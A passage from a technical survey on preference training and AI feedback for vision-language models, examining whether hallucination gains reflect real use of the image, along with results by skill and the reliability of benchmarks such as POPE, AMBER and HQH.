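compared with 0.69 at the start of training. A model that checked the photograph could get close to zero. DPO therefore does reward looking at the image, but the text-only rule is easier to learn, and real pairs may contain many more clues in their wording. If the wording predicted every preference, the loss could reach zero with no help from the image.

A model can also improve its hallucination scores with a text-only rule of leaving out objects that are typical of the scene, since many hallucinated objects are typical ones. But the model then also stops mentioning refrigerators in kitchens that have one.

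*mDPO* shows that Bunny-3B could get its MMHal-Bench score without images in the preference data, but not that the model trained with images had learned to ignore them. Both models saw the image during the test, and they could have reached similar scores in different ways. MMHal-Bench also has only 96 questions, so it could easily miss a moderate difference in grounding.

The remedy in *mDPO* is an extra loss term that compares the same answer under two images:

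$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h(y_w, m) - \beta\,h(y_w, m')\big)\Big]$$

$m'$ is a version of the image with most of its content removed. Both sides use the same text, so a text-only rule leaves this term at 0.69. To lower the term, the model must make the preferred answer more likely with the intact image than with the damaged one. Wang, Zhou and colleagues report less hallucination than with standard DPO. But a model could also lower the term by detecting that an image is damaged, without getting better at reading an intact one.

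### What "context blindness" measures

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, asked a similar question about newer training methods, and the title suggests that DPO-trained models ignore the image. The context they removed, however, was a caption. They used preference pairs from an earlier project called SENTINEL, in which the model receives an accurate description $c$ along with the photograph and the question. Their measure, contextual preference gain, is the difference that the description makes to the margin:

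$$\text{CPG} = \beta\,\Delta(m, c) - \beta\,\Delta(m, \text{no caption})$$

When Qwen2-VL-2B is trained with DPO or either of two variants, SimPO and RDPO, the gain values on 2,000 of the training examples cluster near zero.

Both terms include the photograph, and an accurate caption adds little to what a model can already see. A model with excellent vision could therefore have a gain near zero.

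The gain is also measured relative to the reference model, as Ko and colleagues show in their own derivation. Suppose that before training, the log-odds favor the true answer over the false one by 4 with the caption and by 1 without it. After training, they favor it by 9 and 6. The caption still adds 3, but both margins have grown by 5, so the gain is $0.1 \times (5 - 5) = 0$. A value near zero means that training left the caption's influence about the same, which is a much weaker finding than that the model ignores the caption.

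Ko and colleagues found that models with a higher gain hallucinated less. Their own method, C²-DPO, adds one loss term that raises the gain and another that applies DPO to the input without the caption. Adding both terms to training on the same data lowered the Object HalBench rate from 5.9% to 4.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 2.5% to 1.6% for Qwen2-VL-2B. With only the term that raises the gain, LLaVA's rate stayed at 5.9% and Qwen2-VL's rose to 3.5%, so the correlation is poor evidence that a low gain causes hallucination.

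An experiment in an appendix comes closer to testing whether the model relies on the image. The team retrained Qwen2-VL-2B with other kinds of degraded input, including some that damage or remove the image but keep the caption.

| Degraded input used in C²-DPO training | Object HalBench (%) | AMBER captions with a false object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (same data, no added terms) | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| Caption removed | 1.6 | 16.1 |
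| Caption from another example | 1.6 | 17.1 |
| Noise added to the image | 1.7 | 18.1 |
| Image removed | 1.6 | 18.2 |

Rewarding the model for relying on the image worked no better than rewarding it for relying on the caption, and on AMBER it was slightly worse than adding nothing. Ko and colleagues think that removing the image takes away the main evidence and weakens the comparison. Another possible reason is that C²-DPO also trains the model to pick the right answer from the degraded input, which rewards choosing an answer without the image when that input has none. Ko and colleagues did not measure how much any of these models depended on the image after training.

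### The same caption with the wrong photograph

The appendices of *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* contain the most direct test of whether models trained on AI feedback rely more on the image. Trained models write different captions from the base model, which makes it hard to compare how they treat the same object. Lee therefore used teacher forcing, which means giving each model the same caption word by word and recording the probability it assigns to each next word.

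The fixed captions were the base model's descriptions of 500 COCO photographs. They mention objects 3,711 times, of which 3,177 mentions are true and 534 false. At the first token of each object's name, Lee computed $d$, the log-probability under the trained model minus that under the base model. Averaging separately over true and false mentions gives the selectivity

$$S = \bar d_{\text{true}} - \bar d_{\text{false}}$$

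which is positive if training made false objects less likely relative to true ones. The scoring was then repeated with the same captions but with a different photograph from the set. The image dependence is the selectivity with the right photograph minus the selectivity with the wrong one.

The caption of the kitchen photograph correctly mentions a cat and falsely mentions a refrigerator. If training halves the probability of "cat" and cuts that of "refrigerator" to a twentieth, $d$ is −0.69 for the cat and −3.00 for the refrigerator, and the selectivity is 2.3. The same calculation is then made with a photograph of a beach in place of the kitchen. If the two words change by the same factors as before, the image dependence is zero, and the model has merely learned to mention refrigerators less often, whatever the image shows. If both words instead fall to a twentieth, the selectivity with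 the beach photograph is zero and the image dependence is 2.3. In that case, the probability of "cat" fell less with the kitchen photograph because the cat was in it.

| Model | Selectivity, right image | Selectivity, wrong image | Image dependence (95% interval) | Average $d$, true objects | Average $d$, false objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 4.21 | 0.85 | 3.36 (2.71 to 3.98) | −2.70 | −6.92 |
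| CHAIR-DPO | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.07) | −0.03 | −0.55 |
| CSR | 0.32 | 0.51 | −0.20 (−0.28 to −0.12) | 0.05 | −0.27 |
| HA-DPO | 0.08 | 0.15 | −0.06 (−0.10 to −0.03) | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| POVID | 0.42 | 1.04 | −0.62 (−1.13 to −0.14) | 0.12 | −0.30 |

RLAIF-V training cut the probability of a false object's name to about a thousandth of its former value, and that of a true object's name to about a fifteenth (both geometric averages), so the odds shifted toward true objects by a factor of 67. When the model is given the wrong photograph, the factor is only 2.3. On a logarithmic scale, four-fifths of the shift therefore depends on having the right image. This is strong evidence that the model learned more than which words to avoid, although it also became less likely to name objects that are there.

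For CHAIR-DPO, the wrong photograph makes no difference. Every score is relative to the base model, so a score of zero means that training added nothing to the base model's dependence on the image, at least for these words. The model may still use the image. A negative score, as for POVID, means that training separated true from false objects better with the wrong photograph than with the right one. POVID used distorted images to provoke errors for the rejected answers, which was meant to make the model rely more on the image.

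Lee doesn't test why RLAIF-V is different. RLAIF-V changed word probabilities far more than the others, perhaps because it went through four rounds of training. But the size of the change can't be the whole explanation, since a small change could still depend mostly on the image, and CHAIR-DPO's small change doesn't. The training pairs may matter more. RLAIF-V's labeler checks each claim against the photograph, and both answers in a pair come from the same model with the same settings, so the wording gives fewer clues about which answer is better. POVID learned from rejected answers with inserted errors, which a model may be able to spot from the text alone.

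CHAIR-DPO doesn't fit this account. Its reward also reflects what is in the photograph, and it lowered CHAIRi almost as much as RLAIF-V did, yet it barely changed the probabilities in this test. The test may partly explain this, because it scores an object's name after the base model's caption has led up to it with words such as "and there is a". A model that has learned not to begin such a phrase may show little change at the name, so the zero for CHAIR-DPO could understate its use of the image.

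### Using the image more without seeing better

RLAIF-V depends on the image, yet on POPE it gave nearly the same answers as a base model shifted toward "no". Both results make sense if the base model already had visual information that it didn't fully use when writing captions. Lee has evidence of such information. Among objects that the base model names and a trained model leaves out, the base model's confidence ranks a true object above a false one 68–69% of the time. With the wrong photograph, this drops to 52–54%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

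In Lee's tests, RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO, CSR and HA-DPO all used the base model's original image encoder, so any change in how they handle a photograph must come from later parts of the network. RLAIF-V training most likely made the language model rely more on the image when naming objects in a caption, with little or no improvement in what it can recognize.

Greater sensitivity to the image does not always reduce hallucination. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) runs a model on the original image and on a noisy copy, then favors words that are more likely with the original. When Lee combined it with RLAIF-V, CHAIRi rose from 3.39% to 5.06%, while coverage hardly changed. The base model's CHAIRi also rose, from 14.39% to 14.98%. A word can depend on the image and still be wrong. For example, a tall white cabinet makes "refrigerator" more likely than a blurred gray patch does, so a method that rewards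 this difference will encourage the mistake. A grounded answer must change with the image and also be correct. Swapping photographs tests only whether the answer changes, so someone must also check that it is correct, as Lee did by labeling each object true or false.

### Questions that require the image

Several benchmarks, including MMStar, CV-Bench and MMVP, use questions that a model should not be able to answer from text alone. MMVP has 150 pairs of images that look different to people but that CLIP, the type of image encoder LLaVA uses, encodes almost identically. A pair might show the same dog facing left and facing right, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both images. A model that ignores the images gives the same answer twice and scores zero. Guessing separately for each image scores about 25%, so a model must score higher than that to show that its answers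 depend on what is in the images.

Nam and Jeong ran these tests on many trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, including one trained with their own method, ViPSy. The table also includes SENTINEL, which uses object detectors to check the model's sentences, and TPR, which replaces parts of an answer, topic by topic, with alternatives that the model generated.

| Model | HallusionBench | MMStar | MMVP | CV-Bench |
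|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.8 | 33.4 | 23.3 | 61.9 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 41.8 | 20.1 | 12.0 | 27.8 |
| HA-DPO | 48.1 | 32.7 | 22.6 | 61.4 |
| POVID | 46.5 | 33.6 | 25.3 | 62.6 |
| TPR | 39.8 | 33.2 | 29.3 | 63.6 |
| RLAIF-V | 35.1 | 34.0 | 24.0 | 42.4 |
| OPA-DPO | 47.9 | 32.8 | 28.0 | 59.5 |
| SENTINEL | 47.6 | 33.6 | 24.6 | 61.9 |
| ViPSy | 48.1 | 35.4 | 30.6 | 64.4 |

Most of these models gained little. RLAIF-V, which cut false objects in captions by about four-fifths, answered 36 MMVP pairs correctly, compared with 35 for the base model. Its MMStar score rose by 0.6 points, and Lee separately measured a similar change of 0.7 (interval −1.2 to 2.7). Of the five models Lee tested, only POVID, whose image dependence had fallen, had a significant MMStar gain, at 1.3 points (interval 0.1 to 2.7). How strongly training ties object names to the image is therefore a poor guide to how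 well a model answers questions about the image.

Nam and Jeong observe that earlier methods that sample answers from the model itself, among which they count LLaVA-RLHF, RLAIF-V, OPA-DPO and SENTINEL, either maintain CV-Bench accuracy or lower it. They argue that these methods use the image too little when building preference pairs. The two largest drops, for LLaVA-RLHF and RLAIF-V, may come partly from the test setup, as noted earlier. LLaVA-RLHF also scores below chance on MMVP and on MMStar, where each question has four options, while RLAIF-V lost nothing on either. Of the other two models, SENTINEL showed no change on CV-Bench and OPA-DPO lost 2.4 points.

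The ViPSy paper's own ablation also weakens the explanation. Without its hint about what the photograph contains, ViPSy is ordinary AI feedback, in which a 72-billion-parameter judge picks the best and worst of the sampled descriptions. That alone raised the average of MMStar, MMVP and CV-Bench from 39.5 to 42.5, and adding the hint raised it to 43.5. So about three-quarters of the gain came from a sampling-based method of the kind the paper criticizes, though this version used a strong judge and also trained the image encoder.

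More than half of ViPSy's average gain comes from MMVP, where it got 46 of 150 pairs right, only modestly more than the 37 or 38 expected from guessing. The result was consistent across five training runs, which averaged 30.5% with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, though all five were tested on the same pairs.

### HallusionBench and its pairs

Many of HallusionBench's 1,129 questions also come in control pairs that change the image, for example by altering a chart so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. The score in these papers counts each question separately, so a model that answers "no" to both halves of a pair with opposite correct answers gets 50%, even if its answers don't depend on the image. Only a score for whole pairs would reveal this, and neither Nam and Jeong nor Ko and colleagues report one.

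RLAIF-V scores 35.1% in the first paper and 35.4% in the second, about 11 points below the base model in both. Both teams built on the SENTINEL project, so they may share a test setup, which would make their close agreement weaker confirmation. The base model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, scores 47%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Since it shows no sign of real ability on this test, RLAIF-V's lower score isn't evidence that training reduced that ability. RLAIF-V could score lower because it answers "no" more often or gives answers that are neither "yes" nor "no", but neither paper reports the yes-rates needed to check.

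Most of the other models trained from LLaVA score within about a percentage point of the base model. For example, the one trained with Ko and colleagues' C²-DPO scores 47.0%, against 46.9% for the base. The same method raised Qwen2-VL-2B's score from 51.1% to 52.1%.

### Stronger models and the image encoder

Newer models score well above guessing on most of these tests, which makes their results easier to interpret. Nam and Jeong's training raised MMStar accuracy from 59.8 to 61.7 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 66.3 to 67.9 for InternVL3.5-8B and from 49.5 to 52.2 for Kimi-VL-A3B, but did not change it for mPLUG-Owl3-7B. When they retrained LLaVA five times, its MMStar scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so the three gains are probably more than variation between runs. On MMVP, the four models each gained one to three pairs, which could easily be chance.

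This result and the HallusionBench gains of one to four points on the same models are modest evidence that AI feedback can improve answers to questions about images. They don't establish that the models rely more on the images, because nobody repeated the tests with the images removed or swapped. Better reasoning or more consistent answer formats could also raise the scores.

Nam and Jeong did test the image encoder without the language model. They took the encoder out of the trained LLaVA, froze it, and trained a simple classifier on its output with a few labeled images per category. With eight images per category, accuracy on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet rose from 59.3% to 60.0%. In a second test, a small network used the encoder's output to label which object each patch of a photograph belonged to, and recall rose from 34.7% to 35.9%. Caution, shorter captions and a habit of answering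 "no" can't explain these gains, since the encoder writes no text. However, the gains are small, and Nam and Jeong don't report how much they vary across training runs.

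## Results on attributes, relations, counting and text in images

A caption can be badly wrong even when every object it names is in the picture. In the kitchen photograph, one woman sits at the table and a cat sleeps on a chair beside her. Suppose the bowl is white and caption D reads: "Two women stand at a table with a blue bowl, and a cat sleeps under a chair." This caption makes four mistakes: the number of women, their posture, the color of the bowl and the position of the cat. Its CHAIRi is still zero, because all five kinds of object it names are in the picture. Caption B's CHAIRi is 12.5%, though its only mistake was the refrigerator.

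Researchers sort such errors into attributes (a red bus called blue), counts, relations (a cat on a chair described as under it) and text (a misread street sign).

If feedback training made a model see better in general, errors about attributes, relations, counts and text should become rarer along with invented objects. Caution also helps less with these errors, because a model can omit a refrigerator from a caption if it is unsure, but when asked for the color of a bus, it has to name a color or decline to answer.

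### RLAIF-V's results by skill

Yu and colleagues built the RefoMB benchmark to test RLAIF-V on more than objects. It has 120 images with three instructions each, and the instructions cover eight skills. One photograph shows a family of three on a pedestrian crossing. The model must describe the people in detail (fine-grained perception), say how they are related (relation reasoning) and say what mood the picture conveys (coarse perception). Other tasks include reading text, writing a story, predicting what happens next and explaining code.

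The judge is GPT-4, which is given a description of about 700 words instead of the image. GPT-4V drafted the descriptions, and people then corrected and expanded them over at least three rounds. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4V often misjudged which objects were in an image and how many there were, so they did not use it to judge directly from the image.

For each instruction, the judge compares the model's answer with one from GPT-4V and decides which has fewer hallucinations. The share of these comparisons that a model wins is its trustworthiness win rate. The published scores fit a rule in which a tie counts as half a win. In a check by Yu and colleagues, people agreed with 96% of the judge's verdicts. The results on the 261 test questions are:

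| Skill | Questions | LLaVA-1.5-7B, before → after RLAIF-V | OmniLMM-12B, before → after RLAIF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained perception | 61 | 50.0 → 59.8 | 54.1 → 65.6 |
| Coarse perception | 50 | 31.0 → 46.0 | 56.0 → 55.0 |
| Creative writing | 33 | 22.7 → 39.4 | 43.9 → 54.0 |
| Reading text | 28 | 33.9 → 37.5 | 33.9 → 32.1 |
| Relation reasoning | 38 | 36.8 → 39.5 | 35.5 → 56.6 |
| Attribute reasoning | 32 | 42.2 → 35.9 | 48.4 → 55.7 |
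| Reasoning about time | 11 | 40.9 → 36.4 | 36.4 → 63.6 |
| Logical reasoning | 8 | 12.5 → 31.3 | 6.3 → 29.2 |
| All | 261 | 36.8 → 44.4 | 45.4 → 54.8 |

When scores are converted into wins, the 7B model's total rises from 96 to 116, and 19 of the 20 extra wins come from the first three skills, which cover perception and creative writing. On the other five skills, which have 117 questions in total, it goes from 42.5 wins to 43.5. It loses two wins on attribute reasoning and gains one each on relation reasoning and reading text.

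The single rows are weak evidence. Logical reasoning has only eight questions, so one reversed verdict moves the score by 12.5 points, and the apparent jump from 12.5 to 31.3 is a difference of one and a half wins. Yu and colleagues also report a development split of 99 questions, where the 7B model's attribute reasoning rose from 29.2 to 38.5 instead of falling. The broad pattern still holds when the two splits are combined. The win rate rises from about 39% to 53% on perception and creative writing (199 questions), but only from about 34% to 36% on the other skills (161 questions).

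Selecting the best of 32 answers from the trained 7B model by its own DPO reward raises its win rate on the test split from 50% to 57% on perception and creative writing, but only from 37% to 39% on the other five skills, which widens the gap between the two groups. The learned reward seems to track errors in description better than errors in reading or inference.

The 12B model, OmniLMM, has a different pattern, gaining eight wins on relation reasoning and none on coarse perception. Its relation score also rose on the development split, from 33.3 to 57.1 on 14 questions. So RLAIF-V training can improve more than descriptions, at least in this model. Neither a higher starting score nor a better labeler explains the difference between the models, because the two base models started at almost the same level on relations and OmniLMM labeled its own answers. Neither model clearly improved at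 reading text, even though the training prompts included TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs.

RefoMB's categories also don't match the kinds of error in caption D. "Attribute reasoning" means inferring things like an object's function or a person's identity. Fine-grained perception covers colors, materials and shapes, but also object recognition. The 7B model's lower score for attribute reasoning and higher score for fine-grained perception therefore don't establish whether it confuses colors more or less often.

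Saying less may also improve a model's score here, because the judge picks the answer with fewer hallucinations. The judge also picks the better answer overall, which includes helpfulness, and the 7B model's win rate on that measure rose only from 15.5% to 18.2%. For coarse perception, trustworthiness rose 15 points but the overall win rate rose only 3. The 12B model's overall win rate rose more, from 16.5% to 25.9%, and from 25.0% to 39.5% on relation reasoning, so its gain on relations is harder to attribute to caution.

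### Feedback that names the type of error

RLAIF-V's scoring gives a wrong color the same weight as a refrigerator that isn't in the image. Two other projects from 2024 recorded the type of each error.

*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced HSA-DPO, whose preference pairs Alqahtani and colleagues later reused. GPT-4 and GPT-4V first checked model answers sentence by sentence and labelled each hallucination with its type (object, attribute or relationship), a reason and a severity from 1 to 3. Xiao and colleagues trained an open model on these labels to detect hallucinations. This detector then marked errors in new answers, and a version of LLaVA rewrote those answers without the errors. The rewritten answer became the preferred one in each pair, and the original became the rejected one.

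The detector named the correct type in 74% of cases on a test that Xiao and colleagues labeled by hand, compared with 41% for GPT-4V. The type does not enter the training loss, however. Only the severity does:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - S\,h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here $h$ is the change in log-probability from the DPO loss, and $S$ is the average severity over all sentences of the rejected answer, where a correct sentence counts as zero. A five-sentence answer with one invented object of severity 3 has $S = 0.6$, and one with a wrong color of severity 1 has $S = 0.2$. At the start of training, the loss pushes down the first answer three times as hard as the second. Xiao and colleagues chose this weighting because they consider invented objects more urgent than wrong colors. The feedback covers attributes and relations, but the weighting shifts the emphasis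 of training back toward objects.

On AMBER's yes/no questions, LLaVA-1.5 improved on every type after AI-feedback training. The gains were larger for existence and number than for relations and actions, where they were limited. Xiao and colleagues suggest that relations improved less because relationship errors were too rare in the preference data and are harder to correct.

The gain on existence is the least informative, because a model that always answered "no" would get every one of those questions right. AMBER's overall proportions imply that the correct answers to the remaining questions are split about equally between "yes" and "no". The improvement on number is therefore better evidence that the model learned something beyond objects. The weak result on relations covers only whether objects touch, not positions such as left and right.

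Jing and Du (2024), in *FGAIF*, gave each type of error its own reward. ChatGPT split answers into short segments and listed the facts in each segment by type. For "a cat sleeps under a chair", the object facts are that there is a cat and that there is a chair, and the relation fact is that one is under the other. LLaVA-1.5 checked every fact against the image. Three reward models then learned to predict object, attribute and relation errors, and reinforcement learning used their predictions. At the end of each segment $i$, the model in training receives

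$$r_i = -\big(w_{o}\, r_{i,o} + w_{a}\, r_{i,a} + w_{r}\, r_{i,r}\big)$$

where the three terms are the scores for object, attribute and relation errors and the $w$ are fixed weights. The segment about the cat would lose reward for the relation only.

Jing and Du trained the original 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, not LLaVA-1.5, and broke down its MMHal-Bench ratings (0 to 6) by type of question:

| Model | Absent objects (12 questions) | Attributes and counting (24) | Spatial relations (12) | All (96) |
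|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 0.00 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 1.55 |
| LLaVA-RLHF-7B | 1.83 | 2.42 | 2.25 | 2.04 |
| FGAIF-7B | 3.58 | 3.21 | 3.33 | 3.09 |

Scores improved on all three kinds of question, but AI feedback doesn't account for the whole difference between the first row and the last. The original LLaVA answered "yes" to 99% of POPE's questions, which helps explain its zero on absent objects. Without any reinforcement learning, Jing and Du's model already had a POPE F1 of 81.0, compared with 66.4 for the original LLaVA, so it must have improved before the feedback began. They don't break down that version's MMHal-Bench rating by question type. LLaVA-RLHF, which has the same architecture and learned from human preferences, is a fairer comparison. The gain over it on relations is still about one point on a scale of six.

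Jing and Du also removed the rewards one at a time:

| Rewards used in training | MMHal-Bench rating | Answers with a hallucination (%) | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, attribute and relation | 3.09 | 36 | 83.4 |
| Without object | 2.31 | 56 | 81.5 |
| Without attribute | 2.56 | 45 | 82.4 |
| Without relation | 2.64 | 44 | 82.6 |
| One reward for the whole answer | 2.41 | 60 | 81.4 |
| No reinforcement learning | 1.76 | 67 | 81.0 |

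Each reward helped, and the object reward helped most. Removing either the attribute or the relation reward added eight or nine answers with hallucinations out of 96. The single reward did worse than the three separate ones, which could be because it didn't identify the type of error or because it didn't show where in the answer the error was.

Xiao and colleagues made a similar comparison using coarse feedback from GPT-4V. The model trained on that feedback included false objects in 17.0% of its descriptions on Object HalBench, compared with 5.3% for their full method. On AMBER, however, it covered more of the objects in the picture (53.6% against 47.3%), so part of the full method's advantage may come from naming fewer objects. The severity weighting contributed little, as in Alqahtani and colleagues' runs, since standard DPO on the same pairs produced false objects in 6.7% of descriptions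 on Object HalBench.

The two projects show that detailed feedback improves overall ratings and object scores more than coarse feedback does. Neither project compared a model trained only on object feedback with one trained on feedback about objects, attributes and relations, measuring each type of error separately. That comparison would show whether feedback about attributes and relations reduces those types of error.

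The answers used to collect feedback also matter, because different models make different errors. Yu and colleagues compared the MMHal-Bench ratings of several models without feedback training across the benchmark's eight question types. LLaVA-1.5-7B did best on attributes (3.83) and poorly on counting (1.75). Its ratings across the eight types were almost uncorrelated with those of the original LLaVA (−0.08). Each rating comes from only twelve questions, so these comparisons are rough. Still, Yu and colleagues think such differences explain why LLaVA-1.5-7B learned less from the human corrections in RLHF-V, none of which concerned its own answers. A model may need feedback on its own counting errors to get better at counting.

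### Measures that go beyond a fixed list

OpenCHAIR, a caption benchmark from 2024, can score any object that a caption names, while CHAIR covers only COCO's 80 kinds. In *Measuring the Measurers*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran OpenCHAIR and several other benchmarks on 20 versions of nine open models. InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B had a hallucination rate of 47% on OpenCHAIR and 8.5% on AMBER's captions. The two benchmarks use different images and scoring methods, so the wider vocabulary can't account for the whole gap, but a low rate on a fixed list of objects doesn't guarantee a low rate on an open one.

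OpenCHAIR scores still depend on caption length, despite the open vocabulary. When Yan and colleagues changed the prompt from "Describe the image." to "Provide a description of the image.", the same model's captions shrank from 93 words to 11 on average, and its OpenCHAIR rate fell to 26.5%. OpenCHAIR also misses every error in caption D, because it detects only invented objects. Yan and colleagues cite this as a reason its scores match human ratings less closely (a correlation of 0.68) than those of the other benchmarks they tested. It can't be the only reason, because AMBER's caption score has the same limitation and a correlation of 0.88.

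The HQH benchmark consists of open questions about photographs, 500 for each of eight kinds of content: existence, count, color, action, spatial relation, comparison, environment and text. A judge model first marks the main answer right or wrong, then counts any further false claims. Keeping these two results separate matters because a single hallucination rate can fall when a model makes fewer additional claims, even if it gets no more answers right.

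| Model | Existence and count: wrong answers (%) | Color and action (%) | Relations, comparison, environment and text (%) | Extra false claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.6 | 39.0 | 57.9 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 32.9 | 22.7 | 36.3 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 30.9 | 22.6 | 39.2 | 0.22 |

Yan and colleagues' results give a sense of how much object scores leave out, although the study did not test any model before and after feedback training. If training removed all of LLaVA-1.5-7B's errors about existence and count, the model would still answer 39% of all HQH questions wrong. The exact figure depends on HQH's equal mix of topics, which no real use would match.

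Some of those errors concern spatial relations, which are part of CV-Bench. Most of the trained versions that Nam and Jeong tested gained little or nothing on that benchmark.

### Visual perception in late 2026

The leading models of 2026 are far better at all of these tasks than LLaVA-1.5-7B, but counting and position are still among their weak points. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

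Kelly and colleagues were mainly interested in consistency. They grouped the questions into 136 families of four close variants and collected six answers to each question. If $c_j$ of the six answers to variant $j$ are right, the family's score is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

which estimates the chance that four tries at each variant would all succeed. The score is strict. A model that gives 23 right answers out of 24 gets $\binom{5}{4}/\binom{6}{4} = 1/3$ for that family.

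| Model | Single-try accuracy, all questions (%) | Consistency: math and rule-following (%) | Consistency: space and position (%) | Consistency: vision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 98.3 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.5 | 73.1 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 83.3 | 74.3 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 46.5 | 5.7 | 4.1 |

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The largest causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%). A check against a list of objects would miss both. In 173 of the 303 counting errors, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes, and a second model agreed with it in 84% of cases. Questions with short answers give a model little opportunity to invent objects, so models may still invent them in long descriptions.

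More reasoning before answering helped little with vision. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its consistency rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on math and rule-following but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for the models.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the scores don't estimate how often models err in everyday use. Scores on such tests depend heavily on which questions are chosen. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions that people can solve, the best of eight models reached 65.6% even with three tries per question. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has tasks that require scanning an image piece by piece, such as counting separate regions. People averaged 96% on these tasks, while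 GPT-5.5, the best of the six models tested, solved 9 of 85, though stronger models have come out since.

None of the three benchmarks compares a model before and after feedback training, so their results can't show whether such training helped or hurt the perception of current systems. A test of that would need to include questions about counting and position, where the leading models have more room for improvement than on questions about whether everyday objects are present.

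## How well benchmark scores agree with repeat tests and with people

Many of the gains and losses reported so far are a few points, and some depend on scoring by another model. A benchmark should give similar scores when someone repeats the test or rewords the questions, and its scores should match the judgment of people who look at the images. In *Measuring the Measurers*, Yan and colleagues checked both properties for six public benchmarks, counting AMBER's yes/no and captioning parts separately. They ran each test on 20 versions of nine open models.

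### Four measures from psychological testing

Psychologists have long had to show that a questionnaire measures what it should. Yan and colleagues borrowed four of their measures. Three are Pearson correlations between a benchmark's scores $S$ for the 20 models and a second list of scores $T$ for the same models:

$$r(S,T) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,T)}{\sigma_S\,\sigma_T}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The measures differ in where $T$ comes from.

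- Test-retest reliability: $T$ comes from running the same test again with a different random seed.
- Parallel-forms reliability: $T$ comes from a reworded version of the test.
- Criterion validity: $T$ comes from people who read the models' answers and mark whether they contradict the image.
- Content validity is not a correlation. It is the share of test items that are sound, $N_{\text{valid}}/N$, according to people who check each question and its official answer against the image.

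| Test | Format | Test-retest | Parallel forms | Criterion validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | yes/no | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AMBER, yes/no part | yes/no | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| AMBER, captions | caption | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | caption | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| MMHal-Bench | open questions, judge | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| GAVIE | open questions, judge | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| HQH | open questions, judge | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

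Yan and colleagues built HQH themselves after finding faults in the other benchmarks. Content validity is 0.84 for POPE, which has the labeling errors covered in an earlier section, and 0.90 for the yes/no part of AMBER.

These correlations are imprecise because they come from only 20 models. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.10 to 0.69 for POPE's 0.36, and 0.72 to 0.95 for MMHal-Bench's 0.88. For criterion validity, the intervals are 0.91 to 0.99 for POPE and 0.46 to 0.90 for MMHal-Bench. The two benchmarks therefore probably differ on both measures, but smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

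### Why rewording changes the scores

Yan and colleagues reworded yes/no questions by negating them, which reverses the right answer. For example, "Is there a cat in the image?" might become "Is there no cat in the image?" A model that recognizes the cat and understands both questions should answer "yes" to exactly one of them, so its yes-rates on the two versions should add up to 100%. For some models, the total is far from 100%.

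| Model | POPE accuracy (%) | Yes-rate (%) | Reworded: accuracy (%) | Reworded: yes-rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4-Llama2 | 54.8 | 88.3 | 46.3 | 81.8 |
| Otter | 66.1 | 75.9 | 46.1 | 80.4 |
| MiniGPT4-Vicuna-7B | 54.8 | 20.2 | 49.7 | 18.4 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 79.1 | 32.5 | 50.0 | 2.1 |

Otter's two yes-rates add up to 156%, so it answered "yes" to both versions of at least 56% of the questions. Qwen-VL-7B, by contrast, hardly ever answers "yes" to the reworded questions. Yan and colleagues call this response bias and conclude that it's unclear whether such scores reflect hallucination or only a preference for one answer.

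That conclusion is a little too strong. Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy of 79% on the original questions means it could recognize many of the objects, and it may have failed the reworded ones only because it handles negation badly. Even between people, "no" is an ambiguous reply to "Is there no cat?" Yan and colleagues also gave the other tests an easier version of this check, rewording captioning prompts and open questions with synonyms. The gap between 0.36 and 0.88 therefore overstates how much more fragile POPE is than the other tests.

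But negated questions would be useful for testing models trained on AI feedback. RLAIF-V training made LLaVA-1.5-7B answer "no" more often on POPE, and negated questions could help show why. If the model has become less likely to confirm that an object is present, it should answer "yes" more often when asked "Is there no cat in the image?" If it has only become more likely to write "no" whatever the question, it should answer "no" more often to that question too.

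The problem with caption benchmarks is caption length. A small prompt change that shortened InstructBLIP's captions on OpenCHAIR also changed caption lengths and scores on AMBER.

| Model | Original prompt: CHAIR (%) | Words | Reworded prompt: CHAIR (%) | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
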